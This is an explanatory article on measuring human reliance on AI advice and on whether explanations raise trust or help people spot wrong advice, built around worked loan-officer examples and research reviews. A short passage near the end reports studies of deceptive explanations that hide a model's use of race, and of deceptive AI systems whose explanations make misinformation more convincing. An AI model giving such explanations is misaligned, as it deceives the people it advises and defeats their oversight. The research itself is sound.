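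Like a poll, however, a questionnaire can't show that trust is deserved. In the fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI was right about four and wrong about four, and it was wrong just as often when its stated certainty was high. Yet average trust was about 33 on a scale from 10 to 50, slightly above the midpoint of 30. People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, but a single trust score for the whole system can't show that they were this selective.

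Scharowski and colleagues' videos come close to Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, because they varied the quality of the system, and trust was much lower for the bad systems. But almost anyone can tell that a chatbot is wrong about the colour of the sky, whereas a loan officer may see no sign that her credit model has become less accurate for self-employed applicants, and her trust score could stay the same.

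## How can one tell whether people rely on AI appropriately?

To find out whether a loan officer follows her credit model's bad advice, researchers have to compare her decisions with the right answers and know what she would have decided without the model. They can't learn this from a trust score.

### The two-step experiment

The standard experiment gets this information by asking people to decide twice:

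1. Researchers choose cases whose right answers they know, such as old loans that borrowers either repaid or didn't.
2. A participant studies a case and gives her own answer.
3. She sees the AI's advice, sometimes with an explanation.
4. She gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran an experiment of this kind with 199 people. Each person read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. After answering and rating their confidence, they saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision and got no feedback during the task. The AI was normally right about 86% of reviews, but the researchers picked a set on which it was right only half the time.

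The first answer matters because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. If a loan officer approves a bad loan that the model recommended, her final decision alone can't show whether the advice changed her mind or she would have approved it anyway.

But asking for a first answer changes the behaviour researchers want to measure. People may be reluctant to give up an answer once they have committed to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this made their participants slow to follow the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many real decisions, people see the advice before making their own judgement. An officer who finds the score at the top of the file may rely on it more than she would in a two-step experiment.

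Schoeffer and colleagues study experiments in which people see the case and the advice together. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers need only three figures to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice: the AI's accuracy, the share of its advice that people followed, and the accuracy of their final decisions. But they can't tell from these figures how often the advice changed anyone's mind.

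### Counting right and wrong switches

Suppose a loan officer and an AI model each predict whether the borrowers of 100 old loans repaid. Both are right about 50 loans and both are wrong about 8. Only the model is right about 30, and only the officer is right about 12. Alone, the officer would score 62% and the model 80%.

She changes her mind only when the model disagrees with her, which happens in 42 cases. She switches to the model's answer in 21 of the 30 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 12 cases where it is wrong. Researchers could describe her behaviour in several ways:

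| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final answers that match the AI's | 85 of 100 = 0.85 |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer | 27 of 42 = 0.64 |
| Overreliance | Switches from a right answer to a wrong one | 6 cases |
| Underreliance | Refusals to switch from a wrong answer to a right one | 9 cases |
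| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Of the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which she switches | 21 of 30 = 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Of the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer | 6 of 12 = 0.50 |
| Final accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | 50 + 21 + 6 = 77% |

The agreement and switch fractions measure how much the officer follows the model, but not whether she should. Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR, which take into account who was right. Both leave out the 58 cases in which the officer and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those cases whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment.

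The model alone would have got three more loans right than the officer did with its help. By keeping her own answers, she corrected 6 of its mistakes but threw away 9 pieces of good advice. Provided that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, they improve on the AI only if

RSR × (cases where only the person starts right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

For the officer, the left side is 0.50 × 12 = 6 and the right side is 0.30 × 30 = 9, so she falls three cases short.

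When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 60%, and settles on 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. The formula gives no result if her first estimate equals the advice.

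Weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice made a person's estimate more accurate. The officer's weight of advice is 0.75 whether the applicant's real risk was 58% or 45%, but the advice moved her estimate much closer to the real risk in the first case and further from it in the second.

### Equal accuracy, different reliance

Now suppose the bank tests two explanations of the model's advice on the same 100 loans:

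| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right switches, out of 30 | 21 | 27 | 21 |
| Right refusals, out of 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% | 80% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by three points, but Explanation A does so by making the officer defer to the model more often. When she and the model disagree, she now follows the model's advice 90% of the time if it is right and 75% of the time if it is wrong. The gap between these rates is 15 points, down from 20 without an explanation, so she has become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. Her accuracy rises only because the model is right in most of their disagreements.

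With Explanation B, she follows correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 25% of the time, a gap of 45 points. She accepts no more correct advice than before but rejects more wrong advice. Still, neither explanation makes the officer and the model together more accurate than the model alone, which also scores 80%.

The difference between the explanations would matter more if the model got worse. Suppose the bank starts lending to self-employed people, and for them the numbers are reversed: the officer alone is right in 30 cases and the model alone in 12. If she kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, she would score about 68% with Explanation A and 81% with Explanation B, compared with 80% if she ignored the model.

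Real experiments can produce the same ambiguity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions counted as appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%).

A high RSR can also mislead researchers who look at it alone. Among Schemmer and colleagues' participants who saw no explanations, RSR was 72%, which the team took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was only 30%. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (28% of cases) as when it was right (30%), so they were hardly telling the two apart. They mostly kept their first answers, which were right only 56% of the time.

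In the same study, people who reported more trust in the AI tended to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they were more willing to switch to the AI's advice both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. The links were weak, but they fit the worry that raising trust can make people follow AI advice more often without making them better at judging when it is right.

### Three competing definitions

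Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis looked for peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured it through people's behaviour, and only 22 met their criteria. These studies used three definitions:

- The **traditional** view, used in 10 studies, compares the final decision with the AI's advice. People should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought at first.
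- The **appropriateness** view, also used in 10, looks only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and uses RAIR and RSR.
- The **dominance** view, used in 2, asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

The three views classify the officer's 100 loans, without an explanation, as follows:

| What happened | Loans | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
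|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, she keeps her answer | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Both wrong, she keeps her answer | 8 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Only the model right, she switches | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Only the model right, she refuses | 9 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
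| Only the officer right, she refuses | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Only the officer right, she switches | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

Under the traditional view, the officer's reliance is to blame for 8 mistakes that she would have made without the model. Her 21 right switches are appropriate under that view, but even these count as "overreliance" under the dominance view.

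Studies can report very different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour because they use different denominators, so anyone comparing the rates needs to check these first. The officer accepted 14 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations, which is 70%. In the 12 cases where her first answer was right and the model was wrong, she changed her answer in 6, which is 50%. A formula in the review's appendix divides those 6 by all 42 disagreements, which gives 14%.

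Schemmer and colleagues also require that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone for reliance to count as appropriate. The officer does not meet this requirement with either explanation, although with Explanation B she tells right advice from wrong fairly well.

The studies also share some weaknesses. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Novices may accept advice that a loan officer would recognise as bad, or lack an officer's habit of relying on the score. Seven studies used a simulated AI rather than a real one.

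Attempts to improve reliance had mixed effects. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. The tally is hard to interpret because it mixes different kinds of influence. For example, some of the negative results concern harder tasks, which nobody would expect to improve reliance. The more promising measures included second opinions and designs that make people think before they accept advice.

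### Judging a decision without hindsight

These metrics score decisions by their outcomes. Suppose the officer means to refuse a loan, but the model recommends approving it. She knows that the model is right in 95% of cases like this one and has no particular reason to doubt it, so she approves the loan. If the borrower defaults, the metrics count her decision as overreliance, even though following the advice was sensible.

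Fok and Weld wrote in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that the literature had not defined appropriate reliance well, and suggested judging a person's strategy. By this standard, a person relies on the AI appropriately if she follows it when it is more likely than she is to be right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formal method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were also trying to resolve a contradiction. When people do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone, that suggests they should follow its advice more often. But most of their errors often come from following wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less often. The officer's results show the same contradiction. Of her 23 final errors, 14 came from following wrong advice, but she would have made only 20 errors if she had always followed the model's advice.

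The framework compares the officer with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This person sees the case, the officer's first answer and the model's advice, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. The calculation uses four scores:

- **Baseline:** the better of always following the person and always following the AI. For the officer this is 80%.
- **Benchmark:** what the rational decision-maker would score. If the file always revealed who was right, this would be 50 + 30 + 12 = 92%.
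- **Constrained benchmark:** the best that the rational decision-maker could do while switching exactly as often as the officer did.
- **Actual score:** 77% for the officer without an explanation.

The officer switched 27 times. A rational decision-maker who had to switch 27 times would switch only where the model alone was right, and would score 50 + 27 + 12 = 89%. The officer loses 3 points (92 − 89) because she switches too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 12 points (89 − 77) because she switches in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To compare studies, they divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is also 12 points here.

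This split suggests that the officer would gain much more from learning where the model goes wrong than from general encouragement to use it more.

But the split is the same for Explanation A and Explanation B. The officer loses 6 points to each source with either one, even though she switches too often with Explanation A (36 times, when 30 would be ideal) and too rarely with Explanation B (24 times). An officer who always obeyed would have no discrimination loss, because she would switch every time and have no choice about where to switch. A small discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that a person can tell right advice from wrong, and researchers still need RAIR and RSR to check.

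The 92% benchmark is also generous. If nothing in the files helped to show who was right, the rational choice would be to follow the model in every disagreement, and nobody could expect to beat 80%. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range for the benchmark. They calculate the upper limit as if the answer to every case were known. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and calculate whether the person or the AI tends to be right in each group.

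Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that their participants had relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations. Guo and colleagues found that people in every group had followed it too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Their performance suffered far more because they followed it on the wrong questions.

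Lai and Tan tested how well people could detect fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by combining the participants' judgments with the AI's, so the experiment gave people hardly any chance to improve on the AI. Calculating this rational benchmark before recruiting participants could save researchers from running a study like this.

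Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. The reanalysis found that people who answered first came closer to following the AI the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This is further evidence that asking people to answer first changes how they behave.

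### Problems without an answer key

To calculate any of these scores, researchers need to know the right answers. Benk and Sokol illustrate why this is difficult with a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and she takes it. The path is shorter, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

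By the usual metrics, she relied on the tool appropriately, because its advice was correct and she followed it. But she cared about more than the length of the path. She might have done better to turn back, wait for the fog to clear or ask a more experienced hiker, and an experiment that offered only the two paths would have left out these options.

Because of cases like this, Benk and Sokol doubt that calibrating trust suits open-ended questions. Calibration needs known answers, a standard for judging the AI that stays the same while the person uses it, and goals and options settled in advance.

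Decision theorists call problems that are well defined in this way "small-world" problems. In a "large-world" problem, people may not know all the options or their possible consequences, even with more information. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is close to a small-world problem, whereas deciding whether to leave a job is not.

One reply is to formalise the problem better. Following Guo and colleagues, researchers could reward the hiker for arriving unhurt and add waiting as an option, and the advice to go left might then score badly. Hullman and Hartline, who both worked on the framework, made a related argument with Kale in 2025. They showed that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often leave the problem underspecified. In their view, such studies can mainly describe what people do and can't rigorously establish that they decided badly.

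Benk and Sokol answer that formalising a large-world problem removes its hardest part. Somebody has to list the options and decide how much an injury matters compared with an hour's delay. Once that is done, the choice is almost trivial. They think many experiments already accidentally replace an open-ended problem with a narrow one that suits the available metrics.

The call for better formalisation is convincing when an organisation has already set the goals. A bank can say how much a default costs and how much a good loan earns, so its researchers can calculate how well a loan officer uses the model for the bank's purposes. The call is much less convincing when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, because no researcher can decide how much she should value security over freedom. But some of the chatbot's claims are factually right or wrong, such as how much notice she must give,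 and researchers could test whether she accepts errors in those.

Benk and Sokol would prefer to judge how people decide, by asking whether the options reflected their goals and whether they chose a suitable way of deciding. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call a hiker's choice successful after she was injured. They also offer only a rough hierarchy of decisions, which researchers cannot yet measure in an experiment. Raees and Papangelis found that existing metrics mostly suit advice that people accept or reject, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for AI that writes text.

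### What real conversations add

Participants in experiments answer questions that someone else chose, and a mistake usually costs them a few cents at most. Records of real conversations show how people respond to AI when they ask about something they want to know.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers together with the message each user sent next. The answers came from 98,007 conversations in English, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A language model identified the exchanges in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, and sorted these replies into three types. Users were "accepting" if they carried on without visibly questioning the answer, "checking" if they asked for a source or confirmation, and "challenging" if they disputed the answer or proposed a different one.

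Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Much of this scrutiny came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 70% of answers or more. Sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. A short experiment that reports only an average could easily miss this variation.

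The answers in the records also gave users few sources to check. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software made mistakes, and a small audit suggests that the share correctly flagged is nearer 21% of all answers. That is still about 16 times the share with a web address, although the released records may not include every source that users saw.

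However, the records can't show whether people relied on the chatbots appropriately. They rarely include what the user thought beforehand or did with the answer, and they don't show whether the answer was correct. Nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR without this information. Questioning 28.7% of answers would be too little if half of all answers were wrong, and more than necessary if nearly all were right.

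The label "accepting" can also be wrong, because someone who sends no objection may have opened a link, looked the answer up elsewhere or ignored it, and none of this would appear in the transcript. A user who asks "Are you sure?", meanwhile, counts as checking, even though she is only asking the same system again.

The people in the records may not be typical either, since they had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers use them. The language model's sorting of the replies was also imperfect. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. To estimate overreliance from conversations like these, researchers would have to ask users what they believed beforehand and what they did next, and have experts grade the answers.

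## Do explanations raise the trust people report?

Explanations usually raise the trust people report, but only slightly, and sometimes they lower it. Trust can also rise when an explanation contains no information, so a rise doesn't show that people have learned anything about the system.

### The average across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 records. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust.

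A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.04). Suppose a bank gives explanations to a random half of its loan officers and then asks all of them how much they trust the credit model. The equivalent gap between the two groups' average scores, called the standardised mean difference, is about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). If the standard deviation were 1.25 points on a 7-point scale, the officers with explanations would average half a point more. If one officer were picked at random from each group, the one with explanations would report more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

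Atf and Lewis call the correlation between explainability and trust both "weak" and "moderate". By a common rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so either word is defensible.

The results also varied widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The average could be 0.196 even if explanations had a strong effect in half of the studies and none in the other half.

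How the studies were chosen and combined is another reason for caution. The search required the words "explainability" and "trust", so it could miss papers that used terms like "transparency" or "confidence" instead. Thirty of the 90 studies used interviews or observation, which can reveal why people trust a system but are a poor basis for a correlation.

Pooling very different study designs also makes the result hard to interpret. An experiment that gives explanations to a random half of its participants can show that explanations cause trust, but a survey that asks people whether a system is explainable and whether they trust it can't, because someone who likes the system may rate it highly on both. The analysis mostly didn't cover generative AI, so the figure provides little evidence about chatbots.

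### Doctors and other clinicians

In their review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. They left the word "trust" out of their search because researchers use so many other terms for it.

Two reviews cover more recent work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) included studies of any size, but only those on medical images.

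| Review | Studies of explanations and trust | Trust rose | Mixed results | No effect found | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Trust rose in 73% of the studies in the imaging review but in only 40% of those in Jackson and colleagues' review. The size and design of the studies may explain much of this gap. About two-thirds of the 51 studies in the full imaging review had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. In 20 of the 51, clinicians rated the explanations without a formal comparison. Those studies can show that clinicians trust a system that explains itself, but not whether the explanations increased their trust.

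The same problem affects some of the positive results in the 2024 review. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI system's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it, but this is only a correlation. In a study of pathologists, about 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people aren't always good at judging what changed their minds. In another study, 223 physicians assessed X-rays with and without explanatory annotations, which had little or no effect on trust. The evidence for "no effect" is also uneven, since one of the three studies counted in that category involved two physicians and reached no clear conclusion.

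Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations were most likely to raise trust when they were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice, and that complex or contradictory ones could undermine it. Some clinicians skipped explanations because they were long, repeated what they already knew or delayed a decision. Others read them mainly to confirm what they already thought.

A fall in trust can also be a good result. Jackson and colleagues report a fall in three studies, and in two of them trust fell when the system "explained" incorrect advice. A doctor who sees that a model based a wrong diagnosis on an irrelevant part of a scan ought to trust that diagnosis less.

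In one study in the same review, telling clinicians how well the system performed also increased their trust. This fits the reliabilist view that a track record can be a reason to trust a system, but the study did not assess whether the record justified the increase.

### Citizens and government decisions

Unlike a doctor advised by an AI system, a person whose visa application an algorithm has rejected can't choose whether to follow its decision. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested two kinds of openness that governments could offer such people. These were accessibility, which means that outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explainability, which means that people can learn why it reached its decision.

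Participants read that the government had either denied a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion, or suspected someone of welfare fraud, where officials have more. Explainability affected trust more than accessibility did. It also partly affected trust in the human official, so explaining the software may change how people see the person who uses it. But the effects weren't consistent across the two decisions, so a government can't assume that the results for visas will hold for welfare.

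Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the research in China and again found that explainability increased trust. Unlike in the original, accessibility mattered too, and openness had larger effects on decisions with more discretion. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explainability has therefore increased trust in two very different countries, but the finding that access alone is insufficient may depend on the country.

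The Dutch police use an online tool that advises people whether to report a suspected fraud, such as a fake web shop. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested a mock version in two experiments on representative samples, reported in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. In the first, 717 people received the same recommendation. Some also received an explanation of how the tool worked, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

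Accounts of this experiment differ on how much the type of explanation mattered. An earlier summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), described a "major increase" in trust with little variation between types. But Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports that specific reasons had a substantial effect and a description of the procedure only a small one. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested the effect of telling participants how to get the result they wanted. The 2021 summary described the effect on trust as "limited but real".

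The university also reports that 72% of people the tool advised not to file a report filed one anyway before the researchers rewrote its explanations. In the experiment, 9.4% of those who received specific reasons did so. The explanations can't account for the whole difference, because the 72% were real users who may have lost money, while the people in the experiment were imagining a fraud. Whether fewer reports would be a good thing depends on how often the tool's advice is right.

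Explanations had no detectable effect on trust in an experiment with police officers. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock system that predicted crime, and the officers trusted and followed those that matched their own professional judgement. The sample was 124 officers (Selten, 2021), so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The contrast with citizens still makes sense, because an officer already has an opinion about where crime is likely and can compare the recommendation with it, whereas someone using the fraud tool for the first time may have little besides the explanation to judge it by.

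### Explanations that don't inform

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that citizens may trust a recommendation more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, regardless of the explanation's content. If so, an explanation with no content should also increase their trust.

Psychologists had already found a similar effect between people, who are more likely to grant a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one such as asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether this applies to software. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. One group received no explanations, one received real ones and one received "placebic" ones, which looked like reasons but conveyed no information. A credit model's equivalent might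 be "You scored 540 because our model assessed your application and calculated a score of 540."

The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, so a placebo effect is possible. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect of the explanations' content.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert later used the same design in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, comparing real, placebo and no explanations among 37 adolescents who received recommended maths exercises. They found that explanations could significantly increase trust. This study was also small, but its placebo group is worth copying. Suppose loan officers' average trust in a credit model is 4.0 without explanations, 4.4 with empty ones and 4.5 with real ones. An experiment without the placebo group would show a gain of 0.5, but only 0.1 of it would come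 from the explanations' content.

Without a placebo group, it can be hard to tell what caused a rise in trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of an optimisation program's suggestions for which settings to try next. Scores on Körber's trust questionnaire rose significantly whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language. But people also reported more familiarity with the system, which could have come from using it for longer, and a greater general tendency to trust, which an explanation of one program should hardly change. Some of the increase may therefore have had little to do with the explanations.

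People may also trust a system more because they feel they understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained AI decisions, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised trust by 0.26 points on a 5-point scale and people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points. A statistical analysis suggested that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. However, the researchers didn't test whether people's understanding was correct, so a fluent but wrong description might have had the same effect. Both gains were largest among people with the least experience of such charts, who are also likely to find it hardest to spot errors in a description.

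A false explanation can do more harm than an empty one. In 2020 Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that an explanation can closely imitate a model's predictions while hiding features that users would object to, such as race. These explanations led people with relevant expertise to trust a model they had good reason to distrust. The reverse may have happened with COMPAS, where an imitation that used race may have made the original model look worse than it was. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that such systems can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

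But people don't accept every explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment with three classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Participants saw faithful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations didn't increase reported trust in any of the classifiers, and they reduced it for the best one. The researchers suspected that people expected the software to reason like a human. Even the faithful explanations could look strange, because they reflected statistical patterns that a person wouldn't consider reasons.

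No explanation made people trust the worst classifier, presumably because they could see for themselves that it was nearly always wrong. Unfairness in a credit model would be much harder to notice, because an officer who sees one file at a time can't compare how the model treats different groups of applicants. Misleading explanations are therefore most dangerous where people have no other way to judge the system.

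### Too much detail

Even an accurate explanation can reduce trust if it gives too much information. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied students on an online course who marked each other's work. An algorithm then calculated their final grades. Each student received very little explanation, an explanation of the grading procedure, or an explanation of the procedure with more information about how their own grade was reached.

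Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less if they saw the first version. Explaining the procedure removed this effect, but the additional information brought it back. Students whose grades met their expectations trusted the system about equally in all three versions. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that the study had 103 students, so the number of disappointed students who saw each version must have been small.

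The result suggests that explanations matter most to people who have received bad news, like the refused loan applicant or the people in Grimmelikhuijsen's scenarios. It also suggests that a bank that cares only about trust could describe its scoring procedure and withhold the details of the applicant's own score, even though she needs those details to find an error.

More recent studies also find that longer explanations don't necessarily produce more trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people judged software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions ("BDI"). Although the system was trustworthy, full explanations of an agent's choice lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which give the agent's reason for choosing one action over another, produced more trust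 than full ones, though people didn't consistently prefer them.

Ud Din and colleagues rated few studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more complex explanations were harder to understand and had no significant effect on trust. So adding detail to an explanation doesn't necessarily raise or lower trust.

### When people judge the makers

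An explanation of a system's output may not address why people distrust the system. Atf and Lewis describe a case study by Cech and Wagner of a tool in Vienna that calculated people's carbon footprints. Trust in the tool depended more on who had built it than on how it was explained. Few people can check a carbon calculation, but many have an opinion about whether, say, an airline or a university would do it honestly.

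One case study can't show how common this is, but it fits Knowles and Richards' theory that public trust depends on institutions. It also fits the Melbourne survey, in which confidence in organisations had the strongest link to trust in AI. Researchers could test whether the maker's name affects trust by showing people the same tool and explanation under the names of different makers.

Predictive policing is a case where people object to a system's purpose. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to choose places to police, with help from an AI assistant. Participants saw no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both kinds together. The combination raised the retired officers' reported trust but didn't improve their decisions.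 Only about three officers saw each version, so the evidence for even the rise in trust is weak.

The explanations listed factors such as past crime records and the weather, and how much each contributed to the prediction. Someone who believes the records are biased because police have patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others won't be reassured to learn that the system relied on them. An accurate, easily understood explanation may still confirm their reason for distrusting the system.

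## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

On average, explanations hardly help people notice when an AI is wrong. If they did, they would be worth having even with only a slight effect on trust. People decide better with an AI that explains its predictions than with no AI, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the predictions.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

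Haag pooled 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Each study compared people who saw an AI's predictions with explanations (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) to people who saw only the predictions or had no help.

A gain of five percentage points may be large on one task and trivial on another, so Haag converted every result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

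| People who saw predictions with explanations, compared with | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4,589 |
| People who saw predictions only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 |

If the standard deviation were 10 points, people with explained predictions would score about five points higher than people without help, but only about one point higher than people with unexplained predictions. A randomly chosen person with explained predictions would beat a randomly chosen person without help about 64% of the time, but one with unexplained predictions only about 53% of the time.

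Studies can isolate the effect of explanations only by comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones. If they compare explained predictions with no help, the result also includes the effect of the predictions. Suppose loan officers are right 62% of the time alone, 77% with a credit model's predictions, and 78% with both predictions and explanations. A software company could truthfully advertise that its "explainable AI" raises accuracy by 16 points, although the explanations added only one point.

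Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to groups properly and whether they had excluded many participants afterwards. Explanations improved performance by 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, but by only 0.05 in studies at low risk, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

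The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These estimates are too imprecise to show that all types work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals, for example, runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do modest good or modest harm. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type.

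Haag's analysis measures people's performance rather than their trust in the AI. Atf and Lewis found a link between explainability and trust of about 0.4 on the same scale, more than four times Haag's figure. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different kinds of studies, but it suggests that explanations change what people say about an AI more than how well they use it.

When the average gain is near zero, people could also be accepting more of both the right and the wrong advice, which RAIR and RSR would show.

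### How the early optimism faded

Researchers expected explanations to expose bad reasoning, so that people would know when to reject the AI's advice. People were more accurate in early experiments when the AI explained itself, but this didn't show that they could tell right advice from wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the experiments they reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In Lai and Tan's test with fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people with its help scored 75%. Anything that made those people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

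Some of the first contrary evidence came from models that people can read directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. The model calculated each price as a simple sum, like a points table, using either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some people could see this calculation, while for others the model was a black box.

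People who could see how a model added up two facts to make its predictions were better at guessing what it would predict than people whose model used eight facts and hid its workings. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

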